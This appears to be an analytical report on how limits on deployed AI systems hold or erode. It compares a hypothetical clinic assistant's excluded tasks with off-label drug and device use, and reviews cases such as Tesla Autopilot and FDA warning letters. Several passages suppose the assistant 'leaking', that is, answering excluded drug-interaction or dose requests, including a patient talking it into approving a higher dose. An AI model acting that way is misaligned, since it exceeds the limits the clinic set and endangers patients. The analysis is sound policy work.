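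A colonoscopy study from Poland offers some evidence of lost skill. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI before and after they began using AI to help find polyps. According to HMP Global Learning Network's *AI exposure may reduce polyp detection skills*, the share of these examinations that found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

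The study was observational, so something else that changed at the same time, such as the doctors' workload or the choice of patients for AI, could explain part of the fall. The Hospitalist reports that the rate fell at every centre, though by very different amounts, so an accident at one hospital is unlikely to be the cause. Doctors found cancer in 6 of 795 patients before and 8 of 648 after, too few to show any effect on cancer detection. These doctors had used AI on the same task that the study measured. At the clinic, the equivalent is taking back renewals after months of leaving them to the assistant, rather than handling dose changes that the assistant never touches.

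People may also respond differently to a case because a machine has handed it over. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) tested this with 198 online participants, who judged whether wildlife photographs contained an animal. An AI had deferred on all 80 photographs, and the study varied whether participants learned of the deferral and whether they saw the AI's guess.

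People were right 58.4 per cent of the time with no information about the AI, and 61.9 per cent when they learned only that it had deferred. The researchers suspect that knowing a picture was difficult made people concentrate. Seeing the AI's guess lowered accuracy on average. When people saw only the guess and it was wrong, they were right 41.9 per cent of the time, which is below chance.

People also tended to fail on the same photographs as the AI. Without seeing its guess, they were right on 66.3 per cent of the photographs it had classified correctly and 50.5 per cent of those it had got wrong. A person's average error rate can therefore greatly understate how often they will be wrong on the cases a system declines. This affects abstention more than exclusion, because banning a whole category sends the nurse easy dose changes as well as hard ones.

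The participants were not experts, and Bondi and colleagues doubt that the specific results would carry over to other tasks. Two wildlife specialists who took the same test also did better when they knew the AI had deferred, but their results otherwise differed slightly. Still, the clinic could easily follow the advice by hiding any draft reply and telling the nurse that the assistant declined the message.

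A live screening study suggests that experienced staff can resist an AI's suggestions. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (2026), an AI flagged 1,345 mammograms for an additional review. Senior readers recalled only 55 of the women, 11 of whom had cancer, which is close to the centre's usual rate. The readers reviewed about 90 per cent of the flagged scans at least as fast as a routine one. The figures do not show whether the readers dismissed a cancer in any of the other 1,290 women, as happened in Warren and colleagues' study.

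Tiredness is another reason h isn't constant. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms at workshops, in which specificity was 82.7 per cent in the early morning and 71.7 per cent in the late morning. Their method tracks whether the expert's recent decisions were right and defers less when performance drops. They tested it only on simulated experts, and it needs prompt feedback on whether the expert was right, whereas a clinic might not learn for weeks that a nurse's advice was wrong. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) also accounts for the workload each deferred case adds, which affects how well the person handles the next one.

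A simpler remedy for the clinic is to set aside two hours each morning for the nurse to handle the excluded messages. The 500 messages come to about 24 per working day, or two hours' work at five minutes each. If the nurse has to fit them in at the end of a shift and errs twice as often as a result, total harm is 945 and most of the benefit of exclusion is lost. Setting aside the time would protect that benefit better than a more sophisticated rule for choosing cases.

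### Requests that nobody takes

The formula assumes that somebody answers every excluded request, but often nobody is free to do so. In British radiology, for example, Imperial College London's *New research conducted using Google AI can match or exceed radiologists* reports a shortage of 29 per cent, or almost 2,000 radiologists, and a forecast of 39 per cent by 2029. If an AI hands its hardest scans to a service this short of staff, they join a queue of scans already waiting to be read.

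Waiting for staff can cancel out the benefit of excluding a subtask, even if they do it well. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues ran Google's AI alongside normal screening without letting it affect care. The AI typically finished reading a scan within 18 minutes of the appointment, while the first human reading typically came after about two days. A two-day wait may do no harm in routine screening, but it could matter to a patient who has just taken two drugs that interact.

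In the earlier calculation for dose changes, handing a message to the nurse had a severity weight of 1, the same as an appointment error. If every excluded request has that weight, 500 requests add 500 to the total, and exclusion has no overall benefit. The next table includes this weight and assumes no leakage.

| Arrangement | Harm from dose changes | Harm from drug interactions | Total, with permitted work |
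|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant answers both | 400 | 500 | 1,045 |
| The clinic excludes both | 600 | 300 | 1,045 |
| The clinic excludes drug interactions only | 400 | 300 | 845 |
| The clinic excludes drug interactions and the assistant declines doubtful dose changes | 280 | 300 | 725 |

On these figures the clinic should exclude drug interactions, where the nurse's advantage is large enough to justify the wait, and use the 0.9 confidence threshold for dose changes. The threshold's advantage depends on the nurse getting only 5 per cent of the declined dose changes wrong. If those messages are hard for people too and the nurse gets 15 per cent wrong, the harm from dose changes returns to 400, and the threshold is no better than letting the assistant answer them all. The figure for waiting also includes some staff time, so a clinic that cared only about harm to patients would set it lower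 and find exclusion more attractive.

Some patients will give up instead of waiting. If going without an answer is as harmful as getting a wrong one, and waiting itself does no harm, exclusion does more harm than good once about 9 per cent of the patients give up. The figure is so low because the assistant gives most of these patients a right answer. In practice, going without an answer is often less harmful than getting a wrong one. A patient who can't find out whether ibuprofen is safe with warfarin may not take the ibuprofen, but one who needs a higher dose of heart medicine may get steadily worse.

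Other patients will ask a consumer chatbot. If a fifth of patients do, and it makes as many mistakes as the assistant, total harm is 645 before counting any harm from waiting, the same as with 20 per cent leakage. The clinic can find leaked replies in its own logs, but it has no record of what another company's chatbot told its patients. The chatbot may do worse than the assistant because it can't see the patient's record, or better because it runs on a newer model. If it is better than the clinic's staff, patients who use it may gain.

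Each month, clinic staff could phone a random sample of patients whose requests the assistant had refused and record whether they got an answer, how long it took and who gave it. Clinicians could then grade those answers the same way as the assistant's. Patients will probably be less likely to give up or go elsewhere if the assistant tells them when the nurse will reply.

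## What off-label use of drugs and devices shows about labelled limits

Medicine has decades of data on what happens when an authority limits a product's uses but leaves people free to ignore the limits. Regulators approve a drug or device for certain uses, doctors use it for others, and researchers track how often this happens and how the patients fare.

### What a label restricts

In the United States, the FDA approves a new drug for one or more indications, the conditions for which trials have shown it to be safe and effective. The label lists these indications and limits what the maker may claim. Doctors may still prescribe the drug for anything they judge suitable, though the maker may not directly promote unapproved uses. According to a Dartmouth news release (2006), doctors may do this when, for example, a patient is sensitive to the usual drug, takes another medicine that interacts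 with it, or has tried the approved treatments without success.

The same division applies to devices. The FDA (2026) letter that approved a new use of a bone graft requires the maker to report deaths and serious injuries within 30 days, file yearly sales figures and seek approval before any change that affects safety. The label must also specify the training that practitioners need. The letter doesn't forbid a trained surgeon from using the graft in an operation that the label doesn't mention.

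A label also lists contraindications, the situations in which a drug's risks outweigh its benefits. *Prevalence and relationship with health of off-label and contraindicated drug use* (Blankart and Lichtenberg, 2025) distinguishes these from off-label uses. Off-label use lacks the evidence of benefit that approval requires, while contraindicated use occurs despite evidence of harm. One of the paper's examples is giving certain antipsychotic drugs to patients with dementia, which raises their risk of death.

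The clinic's limits differ in the same way. Its rule against drug-interaction questions resembles a contraindication, because staff found that the assistant got a quarter of them wrong and the clinic rejected that risk. Writing a letter certifying fitness to fly is only off-label, because nobody has tested the assistant on it and the size of the risk is unknown.

### How often doctors go beyond the label

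In *Off-label Prescribing Among Office-Based Physicians* (2006), Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford used a 2001 national survey of US doctors to match 160 common drugs to the diagnoses for which doctors prescribed them. They found that 21 per cent of uses were off-label. Of those, 73 per cent had little or no scientific support, so about 15 per cent of all use was both off-label and poorly supported.

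Rates of off-label use varied widely between drugs. For gabapentin, an epilepsy drug, 83 per cent of use was off-label. The strength of the evidence for these uses also varied. According to a summary by AHRQ, the US agency for healthcare research, only 4 per cent of off-label use of psychiatric drugs had strong evidence behind it.

The newest US estimate is similar. Blankart and Lichtenberg analysed 1.6 million outpatient prescriptions from 2016 to 2021 and put the off-label share at 25 per cent. They counted a prescription as on-label if the patient had any condition for which the FDA had approved the drug. When they considered only the condition linked to the prescription, the off-label share rose to 44 per cent. Published rates therefore differ partly because researchers count off-label use differently.

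They also classed 54 per cent of prescriptions as contraindicated, and the share was higher for on-label prescriptions (56 per cent) than for off-label ones (49 per cent). Prescribing a drug for an approved use evidently doesn't ensure that it suits the patient. But the 54 per cent is probably a poor guide to how often doctors take serious risks, because a prescription counted as contraindicated if it matched any one of the contraindications in the researchers' database, which lists 17 for omeprazole, a very common stomach drug. A British study that they cite looked at hazardous combinations of drugs and found them each year in only about 4 of every 1,000 patients on several medicines.

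### Whether off-label use does harm

Eguale, Buckeridge and colleagues (2016), in *Association of Off-label Drug Use and Adverse Drug Events*, followed 46,021 adults in Quebec who received 151,305 new prescriptions between 2005 and 2009. Electronic clinic records included the reason for each prescription. HMP Global Learning Network reports that 11.8 per cent of the prescriptions were off-label and that 81 per cent of those lacked strong evidence.

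Patients had 19.7 adverse drug events per 10,000 person-months of off-label use, compared with 12.5 for on-label use. That is roughly one extra event for every 116 people who take a drug off-label for a year. After adjustment for differences between patients and drugs, the risk was 44 per cent higher with off-label use.

Off-label use without strong evidence carried a 54 per cent higher risk than on-label use. For off-label use with strong evidence, the estimated risk was 10 per cent higher (confidence interval 12 per cent lower to 38 per cent higher). Eguale and colleagues describe this as the same risk, though the interval is also consistent with a moderate increase. Doctors may turn to unproven uses when a patient is unusually ill or has no other options left, and statistical adjustment can't fully remove that difference between patients.

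These results suggest that whether evidence supports a use matters more than whether the label lists it. Labels reflect the evidence imperfectly because a company has to pay for trials and apply for each new indication. If an old drug proves useful for another disease, its maker may have no reason to do either.

### A clotting drug that spread to general surgery

Recombinant factor VIIa is a protein that helps blood clot. The FDA approved it in 1999 for people with haemophilia who had developed antibodies against the standard treatment. Surgeons soon began to use it for other patients who were bleeding heavily.

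*Off-label use of recombinant factor VIIa in U.S. hospitals* (Logan, Yank and Stafford, 2011) estimated national use of the drug from discharge records. According to Medical Xpress (2011), off-label cases rose from 125 in 2000 to 17,813 in 2008. Over the same period, use for haemophilia grew less than fourfold. By 2008, 97 per cent of hospital use was off-label, mostly in heart surgery, injuries and bleeding in the brain.

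Much of this growth came before anyone knew whether the drug helped such patients. Yank and colleagues reviewed the evidence on five off-label uses in *Systematic Review* (2011) and found no reduction in deaths. In heart surgery, the drug raised the share of patients who had a dangerous clot by about 5 percentage points. In patients with bleeding in the brain, it raised the share who had an arterial clot by 3 points at medium doses and 6 at high doses. Injured patients given the drug were less likely to develop a severe lung complication, so it may have done some good. The evidence was weak for most uses.

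The trials of recombinant factor VIIa for brain haemorrhage show how an early success can mislead. Lin, Moltzan and Anderson (2012), in *The evidence for the use of recombinant factor VIIa in massive bleeding*, describe a trial of 400 patients in which the volume of blood in the brain grew by 29 per cent with a placebo but only 11 to 16 per cent with the drug. Fewer patients died with the drug, too. That result gave doctors good reason to try it. But in the next trial, with 841 patients, as many people died or became severely disabled with the drug as without it. At the higher of two doses, 9 per cent had an arterial clot, compared with 4 per cent on placebo.

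Researchers then spent years looking for patients who might still benefit. In *Recombinant factor VIIa versus placebo for spontaneous intracerebral haemorrhage*, Broderick, Naidech, Elm and colleagues (2026) treated 626 carefully selected patients within two hours of the first symptoms. The drug again slowed the bleeding but did not improve recovery at six months. Life-threatening clots occurred in 15 of the 328 patients who received the drug and 4 of the 298 who received a placebo. The researchers are now testing it in patients at greatest risk of continued bleeding.

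In 2006, a national advisory committee in Canada wrote conditions for off-label use of the drug. After reviewing newer trials, it advised hospitals to stop using the drug for bleeding in patients without haemophilia. Supplies of the drug from Canada's main blood service peaked in 2008 and fell slightly over the next two years, before the committee changed its advice. Doctors may have been responding to the disappointing trials, but the figures don't show why they used less.

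### A bone graft that spread through the spine

In 2002 the FDA approved Infuse, which contains a protein that makes bone grow. Surgeons soak a sponge in the protein and place it between two vertebrae to fuse them. The approval covered operations on one level of the lower spine, through the front of the body, with a particular metal cage.

Ong, Villarraga, Lau and colleagues (2010), in *Off-Label Use of Bone Morphogenetic Proteins in the United States*, counted 23,900 operations that used these proteins in 2003 and 103,194 in 2007. About 13 per cent of the operations between late 2002 and 2007 could have been on-label, because only 16.6 per cent were first-time fusions through the front of the lower spine, and almost a fifth of those did not include a cage or similar device. The largest group, at 30 per cent, was fusions of the lower spine from behind. Another 14 per cent of the operations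 were in the neck.

The neck operations turned out to be dangerous. The protein causes swelling, which matters little in the lower back but in the neck can close a patient's airway. *Changes in Recombinant Human Bone Morphogenetic Protein-2 Use in Posterior Fusion* describes patients who needed a breathing tube again after surgery, and some who died. In July 2008 the FDA warned doctors of life-threatening complications when the protein is used in the neck.

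*A Narrative Review on Recombinant Human Bone Morphogenetic Protein 2* (von Benecke, Tarsitano and colleagues, 2024) reports that surgeons' use of the protein had risen to a peak of 29 per cent of all spinal fusions by 2010. By 2015, use had fallen to about 40 per cent of that peak. According to a different database, it has since recovered somewhat, from 16 per cent of fusions in 2019 to 20 per cent in 2022.

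Only some off-label uses were harmful. Two independent reviews of the maker's data compared the protein with the standard graft, bone from the patient's own hip, and found about the same rates of fusion and overall success after two years. With the protein, complications were more common in neck surgery, and unwanted bone grew more often after one type of operation done through the back. A blanket ban on off-label use would have stopped the neck operations, but also others in which the protein worked about as well as the hip bone.

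In February 2026 the FDA approved Infuse for transforaminal lumbar fusion, in which the surgeon reaches the lower spine from behind and to one side. This was a common off-label use of the protein, and surgeons had been doing such operations for about two decades. The maker, Medtronic (2026), says that the trial assigned 493 patients to one of two doses or to their own bone, and that an independent committee stopped enrolment early because both doses had met their targets. The trial supports the approved doses in patients who match the label, but it can't show that all the earlier operations were justified.

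### Stents in harder cases

Drug-eluting stents are small mesh tubes that hold open a blocked heart artery and release a drug to stop it from narrowing again. The FDA approved the first one in 2003 for fairly simple blockages. Within about two years, roughly half of the patients who received one had a more difficult blockage that the label didn't cover. In two 2007 studies in the medical journal JAMA, Beohar and colleagues put the share at 47 per cent of 5,541 patients, and Win and colleagues put it at 55 per cent of 3,323.

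Win and colleagues also found that 17.5 per cent of the off-label patients died, had a heart attack or needed another procedure on the same artery within a year, compared with 8.9 per cent of the on-label patients. This difference is weaker evidence for keeping to the label than it looks, because people with difficult blockages would probably have done worse with any treatment.

Marroquin and colleagues published a more useful comparison in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2008. Among patients with blockages outside the stents' labelled uses, they compared those who received drug-eluting stents with those who received the older bare-metal stents. After adjustment, the risk of death or a heart attack was no higher with the newer stents, and fewer patients needed another procedure. These results made the off-label use defensible, although the study was not a randomised trial.

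For the same reason, the clinic should judge the assistant's work on dose changes against the nurse's, not against the assistant's record on renewals.

### Warnings and controlled dispensing

A regulator can try to stop a dangerous use by adding a warning to the label. The warning on cisapride, a heartburn drug, is the classic example of one that failed. The drug could cause a fatal heart rhythm in people who took certain other medicines or had certain illnesses. In June 1998 the FDA strengthened its boxed warning, the most prominent kind on a US label, and the maker wrote to doctors.

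In *Contraindicated Use of Cisapride* (JAMA, 2000), Smalley and colleagues compared prescriptions at two managed care organisations and a state Medicaid programme in the year before the warning and the year after. The share of users with a contraindication fell from 26 to 24 per cent at one site, from 30 to 28 per cent at another and from 60 to 58 per cent at the third. The drug's maker ended general sales in the United States in 2000.

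Blankart and Lichtenberg cite a similar result for drugs that treat anaemia, where changes to labels and policy did not reduce prescribing for unsupported uses.

The bone graft is a more encouraging example. Its use in fusions through the front of the neck fell from a peak of 11.1 per cent in 2009 to 4.1 per cent in 2015. *Trends in Bone Morphogenetic Protein Usage* (2014), a study of hospital records up to 2010, also found a fall after the FDA's advisory, though many surgeons continued to use it. The advisory may have had more effect than the one on cisapride because it named a single operation, and because surgeons soon notice when a patient can't breathe. Doctors prescribing cisapride had to know every other medicine the patient took, and most patients with a contraindication came to no visible harm.

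*Bone morphogenetic protein use in spine surgery in the United States* (2017) compared how use of the protein changed after the FDA's advisory and after a critical article in *The Spine Journal* in 2011. Use in spinal fusions as a whole fell faster after the article. Operations through the front of the neck were the only ones in which it fell faster after the advisory. The paper suggests that surgeons may pay more attention to their own journals than to the regulator, but there are other explanations. The FDA had warned only about the neck, so its advisory had little reason to affect other operations. In June 2011, around the time of the article, the press also reported a federal investigation of the maker, and a Senate committee opened an inquiry.

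A stronger approach is to make the pharmacy withhold the drug until someone has met a condition. The FDA has required this for several drugs.

| Drug | Main danger | What the US programme required before dispensing |
|---|---|---|
| Isotretinoin, for severe acne | Birth defects | Registration of the doctor, pharmacy and patient, and a negative pregnancy test if the patient could become pregnant |
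| Thalidomide, for a complication of leprosy and later for a blood cancer | Birth defects | Similar registration and pregnancy tests |
| Clozapine, for schizophrenia that other drugs don't help (until 2025) | A severe loss of white blood cells | Registration and regular blood counts |

A busy doctor can overlook a warning, but a pharmacist can't fill the prescription without an authorisation. These programmes still fail sometimes, and some women have become pregnant while taking isotretinoin.

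Such programmes also do not necessarily confine a drug to its labelled use. After the FDA approved thalidomide for leprosy in 1998, most US prescriptions were for cancer, although the FDA did not approve it for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, until 2006. The programme controlled the danger to unborn children and left doctors free to look for new benefits. That danger was arguably a better target than off-label use, since birth defects are equally serious whatever disease the mother has.

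Controlled dispensing can also keep a drug from a patient who needs it, because the pharmacy may turn them away. Clozapine is often the only drug that works for people with severe schizophrenia, and a missing form or late blood test could interrupt their treatment. In November 2024 the FDA's advisers voted 14 to 1 that the programme was no longer necessary for safe use. In February 2025 the agency stopped expecting doctors and pharmacies to take part, and that June it formally removed the programme. It said that the danger remained and that doctors should still order the blood tests, but the tests are now advice rather than a condition of dispensing. Unlike erosion, this change was made openly and with stated reasons, and researchers can now check whether blood testing declines.

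### Why use drifts

Most drift into off-label use begins with a patient whom the approved treatments can't help. A surgeon whose patient is bleeding to death will try almost anything, and Drug Topics' *Recombinant factor VIIa* describes how reports from military and civilian surgeons gave the drug a reputation as a miracle. Such reports are poor evidence that the drug works, because surgeons credit the drug when the bleeding stops and blame the injury when the patient dies.

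Success on one task also makes similar tasks look safe. Relias Media's *News Briefs* gives the example of doctors who prescribe asthma drugs for other lung diseases, which is a reasonable extension. Surgeons who used the bone protein at the front of the lower spine could reasonably expect it to work from the back too. Using it in the neck must have seemed only slightly different, but the swelling it causes could be fatal there.

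Financial incentives also encourage use beyond the label. Factor VIIa cost between $5,000 and $10,000 per use, and its maker sold about $1.5 billion worth in 2010. It could hardly have earned that much if doctors had prescribed it only for the rare form of haemophilia on its original label. Insurers can limit off-label use by refusing to pay, but they don't always follow the evidence. In a Swiss study of cancer drugs cited by Blankart and Lichtenberg, insurers were no more likely to pay for an off-label use when trials supported it.

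Companies have also promoted off-label uses directly. In 2004 the drug company Warner-Lambert pleaded guilty over marketing gabapentin for unapproved uses and agreed to pay more than $430 million. Marketing can't fully explain the drug's popularity, though. Radley and colleagues found that 81 per cent of amitriptyline use was also off-label, and companies had little reason to promote that old, cheap antidepressant by 2001.

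Companies can also promote a product through research. Von Benecke and colleagues, some of whom work for a company that develops bone grafts, report that the Senate inquiry found Medtronic had been heavily involved in writing and editing journal articles by doctors it paid as consultants. A surgeon who read those articles would have taken them for independent evidence.

US law now leaves companies more room to discuss off-label uses. In 2012 a federal appeals court overturned the conviction of Alfred Caronia, a sales representative who had promoted a narcolepsy drug for other conditions. The court held that the government could not prosecute him simply for truthful speech about a lawful use. The decision binds only the courts in that court's circuit, and false or misleading claims remain illegal everywhere. Under FDA guidance from January 2025, companies may send doctors sound scientific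 publications about unapproved uses if they state clearly that the agency has not approved those uses.

Drift continues partly because few people see its results. The Hospitalist's *An arena of the unknown* points out that US doctors don't have to record what a prescription is for, which is why Eguale and colleagues used records from Quebec, which included this information. Doctors also may not realise that a use is off-label. In *Polypharmacy in Pediatric Palliative Care* (2025), clinicians identified 175 off-label uses among 951 treatments, while pharmacists who reviewed the same treatments found 313.

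Reports of side effects have the same gap. In Germany, only 3.5 per cent of 20,854 reports of drug reactions in children were explicitly marked as off-label, according to *Analysis of the reporting of adverse drug reactions in children and adolescents*. Off-label use is so common in children that the true share was probably much higher. Such reports also don't show how many patients took the drug without trouble. In its letter on the bone graft, the FDA asks for yearly sales figures to help estimate this, but total sales don't show how many surgeons used the graft off-label.

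### The case for going beyond the label

Some patients would go without treatment if their doctors kept to the label. Companies have often tested drugs only in adults, so a doctor who treats a child may have no approved option. *Influence of data disclosures on physician decisions about off-label uses* (2022) cites a study in which 62 per cent of children's outpatient visits ended with an off-label prescription, and an estimate that 50 to 75 per cent of cancer drug use is off-label.

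Off-label use can be standard care. *Off-label prescribing for allergic diseases in children* notes that guidelines for treating children recommend some off-label uses, often without mentioning that they are off-label. In cancer care, a drug that works against one tumour may work against another with the same mutation, and a patient with a rare cancer can't wait for a company to run a separate trial.

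The evidence on whether off-label prescribing harms children is mixed. *Safety of Off-Label Pharmacological Treatment in Pediatric Neuropsychiatric Disorders* found adverse reactions with 13.0 per cent of off-label prescriptions and 13.4 per cent of on-label ones at an Italian hospital. But children who took two or three off-label drugs had many more reactions than those who took none. Children who need several such drugs are probably the most seriously ill, so the drugs may not explain the difference.

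Off-label use can also show that a label is too narrow. Doctors used tenecteplase, a clot-dissolving drug for heart attacks, to treat strokes for years before the FDA approved it for that purpose in 2025. Yet factor VIIa looked just as promising in its early trials. The two drugs differed in the results of later trials, which no doctor could have known at the start. When off-label use is a patient's only option, *Off-Label Medication* therefore recommends monitoring it closely through registries, observational studies and trials where possible.

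### How far the comparison applies to AI

Users have similar reasons to push an AI system beyond its limits. Patients who can't reach a nurse will ask the clinic's assistant about drug interactions. Staff who see it handle thousands of prescription renewals well may start to trust it with dose changes, just as surgeons went from using a product in the lower back to using it in the neck.

A notice above an AI system's message box is like a warning on a drug label, and the cisapride figures suggest that it will change little by itself. An account that can't alter a dose is more like a pharmacy that won't dispense clozapine without a blood test. Like the clozapine programme, this restriction can also block legitimate requests.

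But a drug has no means of blocking an off-label use. Once a surgeon has factor VIIa, it works the same way in a patient with or without haemophilia. Software can check a request and decline it, so it can limit what people use it for as well as who has access. The limit then depends less on a hurried user's judgement, but more on how well the software recognises excluded requests.

Software can also record every request. In 2010, Ong and colleagues published their count of operations up to 2007, and they had to infer from billing codes which were off-label. The clinic could count the excluded requests that its assistant answered yesterday. It could also count those the assistant refused, whereas no database records when a surgeon considered a drug such as factor VIIa and decided against it.

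An off-label rate, such as the 97 per cent for factor VIIa, is a share of all use, whereas leakage is a share of excluded requests. If the assistant answered 100 of its 500 excluded requests, leakage would be 20 per cent, but those answers would make up only about 1 per cent of everything it answered. Even if it answered all 500, 95 per cent of its answers would still be within scope, so a supplier could truthfully describe almost all use of its product as permitted although the limit had failed.

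Logs show what the assistant wrote but not what happened to the patient. To find out whether an answer did harm, the clinic would have to link it to later appointments and hospital visits. The Quebec study was possible because the clinics recorded both the reason for each prescription and its result.

Another difference is who decides to exceed the limit. The law lets doctors prescribe off-label because they have training, can examine the patient and may have to answer for a mistake. A patient who talks an assistant into approving a higher dose has none of those safeguards. The argument for letting doctors depart from a label therefore applies better to a doctor who uses an AI device outside its intended purpose than to an assistant that deals with patients directly.

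Finally, a drug stays the same for decades, so Broderick and colleagues' 2026 trial of a protein that went on sale in 1999 was still relevant. But an AI supplier may replace its model before the clinic has finished testing it. The supplier can also remove a dangerous ability from every customer's system overnight, while a drug company can't change tablets already in people's homes. The supplier can restore the ability just as quickly, without a trial like the 493-patient one Medtronic needed for one more spinal operation.

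## How limits on deployed AI systems have been loosened or ignored

Nobody has tracked limits on AI systems as closely as researchers have tracked drug labels, so the evidence is mostly investigations, warning letters, court cases and news reports about limits that were loosened or ignored. The five cases below differ in who loosened or ignored the limit: the people using the system, the company selling it, a customer who wanted more from it, or its maker.

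### Medical devices sold and used beyond their clearance

Most AI medical devices in the United States reach the market through the 510(k) procedure, in which the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. In *Rebooting FDA Regulation of Medical AI*, Kim (2026) counts 1,195 of 1,247 AI devices that took this route. The clearance covers a stated use. Some simple devices need no clearance if their makers sell them only for a use defined in the regulations.

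Exer Labs relied on one of these exemptions by listing its Exer Scan software as equipment for measuring exercise. But on its website, the company offered to "Diagnose and Treat MSK Disorders" (problems of the muscles and skeleton) and to screen patients with Parkinson's disease and cerebral palsy. In a warning letter, *Exer Labs, Inc. MARCS-CMS 699218* (2025), the FDA said these were new uses outside the exemption and asked the company to stop selling the product for them.

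The exemption made the limit easy to exceed, because the FDA doesn't review exempt products before they go on sale. The company also had no procedure for handling complaints, so it could easily have missed harm from the extra uses. Later in 2025 the FDA sent a similar letter to SeniorLife Technologies, which had listed its app under the same exemption. According to Covington's *Quarterly Medical Device Warning Letters Update* (2025), the agency objected to claims that the app could "pre-diagnose" conditions including Alzheimer's disease.

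Clearances that exclude specific uses can fail in the same way. Under its 2012 clearance, RadLogics' software for analysing chest scans was not meant to provide the primary interpretation. AuntMinnie's *FDA hits RadLogics with warning letter* reports that the FDA later accused the company of promoting the software well beyond those terms.

An early attempt to measure how common such marketing is came from Clark, Kim and Aphinyanaphongs (2023), in *Marketing and US Food and Drug Administration Clearance of Artificial Intelligence*. They compared the clearance summaries of 119 software-heavy devices with the makers' advertising. For 15 devices, the advertising claimed AI that the summary didn't mention. For another 8 it hinted at AI with words such as "smart", and for the remaining 96, or 81 per cent, the two matched. (The abstract gives 84 per cent because it counts each ambiguous device as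 half a match.)

These figures cover claims about technology, which may or may not involve a new medical use. One of the 15 devices was NovaGuide 2, an ultrasound system cleared for measuring blood flow in the brain. The researchers counted it because its advertisement promised "cutting-edge AI". The same advertisement said the system could help identify brain diseases, which is arguably a bigger step beyond the clearance, but they didn't classify devices on that basis. In a commentary described in *Study* (Craven 2023), Nigam Shah and colleagues at Stanford warned that developers might learn that misleading claims carry no penalty, since the FDA struggles to police marketing even for drugs.

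Nobody seems to have measured how often clinicians use AI devices outside their intended purpose. A count for children would lack even a starting point because, as AuntMinnie's *Physicians prod U.S. FDA for pediatric AI regulatory carveout* reports, no database readily shows which AI devices are available for them. Only 18 of 723 radiology devices carried a specific label for children.

The evidence is better on what happens when hospitals do use adult tools on children. *Performance of adult-trained artificial intelligence models in paediatric imaging* (Laborie, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 20 studies, and all but two reported worse performance in children. Lung nodule detection tools found 68 to 100 per cent of nodules in adults but 26 to 68 per cent in children. Results were worst in children aged two or under.

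Such use can happen without anyone deciding on it. *Artificial intelligence in paediatric neuroradiology* describes how, in hospitals that treat both adults and children, software that looks for bleeding in adults' brain scans could process a child's scan by accident. A simple age check would prevent this. Kim describes a more gradual change involving Brainomix 360 Triage Stroke, which alerts doctors to scans that may show a stroke so that they read those first. If its alerts keep proving right, doctors might begin to treat an alert as a diagnosis. The example is hypothetical, but it resembles the way success with one use of a drug encourages other uses.

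As with drugs, some off-label use may be reasonable, and the label is a weak guide to the evidence. Laborie and colleagues cite an analysis of 149 AI devices labelled for children, of which only 28 had reported validation data that included children. Another 22 had been validated only on adults, and there was no information for the rest. A hospital that tested an adult tool on its own young patients could know more about the tool's safety than a hospital that relied on the label.

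The FDA still acts mainly against sellers. A 2024 law article, *Regulating the Off-Label Use of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*, argues that the agency has failed to consider the possible consequences of clinicians using AI devices off-label.

### Autopilot on the wrong roads

Tesla's Autopilot steers the car and controls its speed, but the driver has to supervise it constantly. Tesla's manual said the steering feature was for motorways and similar roads without crossings, but the car let drivers turn it on elsewhere. In 2017 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes but can't make rules, recommended that carmakers restrict such systems to the conditions they had designed them for. Tesla answered that such a restriction didn't suit a driver-assistance system, because the driver decides where to use it.

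The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which can order recalls, opened an investigation in August 2021. The Washington Times (2024) reports that it reviewed 956 crashes. IoT World Today's *Tesla Faces New Probe Into Autopilot Recall* gives the numbers in three groups:

- In 211 crashes, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard.
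- In 111, the car left the road after the driver had switched off the steering feature by accident.
- In 145, the car left the road because poor conditions reduced its grip.

These groups make up about half of the 956 crashes. The largest group concerns attention rather than road type, so the figures are stronger evidence of drivers failing to supervise the system than of drivers using it in the wrong place. According to Teslarati's *Tesla Autopilot investigation closed recall query opened*, the agency found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a part.

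NHTSA blamed the design as well as the drivers. Autopilot operated in many situations, but its system for keeping drivers engaged was weak, which left a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected and what the car could do. The name probably raised those expectations. A driver who had covered thousands of uneventful miles would also have had little reason to expect the next road to be different.

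NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) records that Tesla filed a recall on 12 December 2023 for every model with any version of Autopilot. The remedy was a software update that made warnings more prominent and added checks when drivers used the steering feature away from motorways. Drivers who repeatedly ignored the warnings could lose access to the feature. After the update, an attentive driver could still turn the feature on where the manual advised against it.

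NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024 and on the same day opened another into whether the remedy was adequate. *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists "usage in environments the system is not designed for" among the problems to examine. Cars with the update had crashed, and the agency's first tests of updated cars had raised concerns. Part of the remedy applied only if the owner opted in, and the driver could easily reverse it. The drivers who need an optional safeguard are the least likely to use it, because those who find the warnings irritating have the most reason to leave it off.

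By January 2026, 2,007,492 of 2,031,220 cars (almost 99 per cent) had received the update, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). This figure measures only delivery. To show that the remedy worked, the agency would need to compare crashes per mile before and after the update, ideally by type of road. It doesn't seem to have published such a comparison.

In August 2025 a Florida jury found Tesla partly responsible for a fatal 2019 crash and awarded about $243 million against it. The driver had been using Autopilot on a road that ended at a junction, and had bent down to look for his phone. In December 2025 California's Department of Motor Vehicles found Tesla's use of the name "Autopilot" misleading. The following month Tesla stopped including Autopilot with new cars in the United States and Canada, but it kept selling Full Self-Driving, a more capable system that also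 needs supervision.

### Facial recognition as grounds for arrest

Police facial recognition software compares a picture of a suspect with a database of photographs and returns the most similar faces. Police departments commonly tell officers to treat a match only as a lead and to find other supporting evidence before arresting anyone.

This rule has a statistical basis. If the software searches a million photographs and wrongly matches one face in 100,000, it will return about ten innocent people. Even if the culprit is in the database and the software finds him, a match picked at random has about a 1 in 11 chance of being right. If he isn't in the database, every match is wrong.

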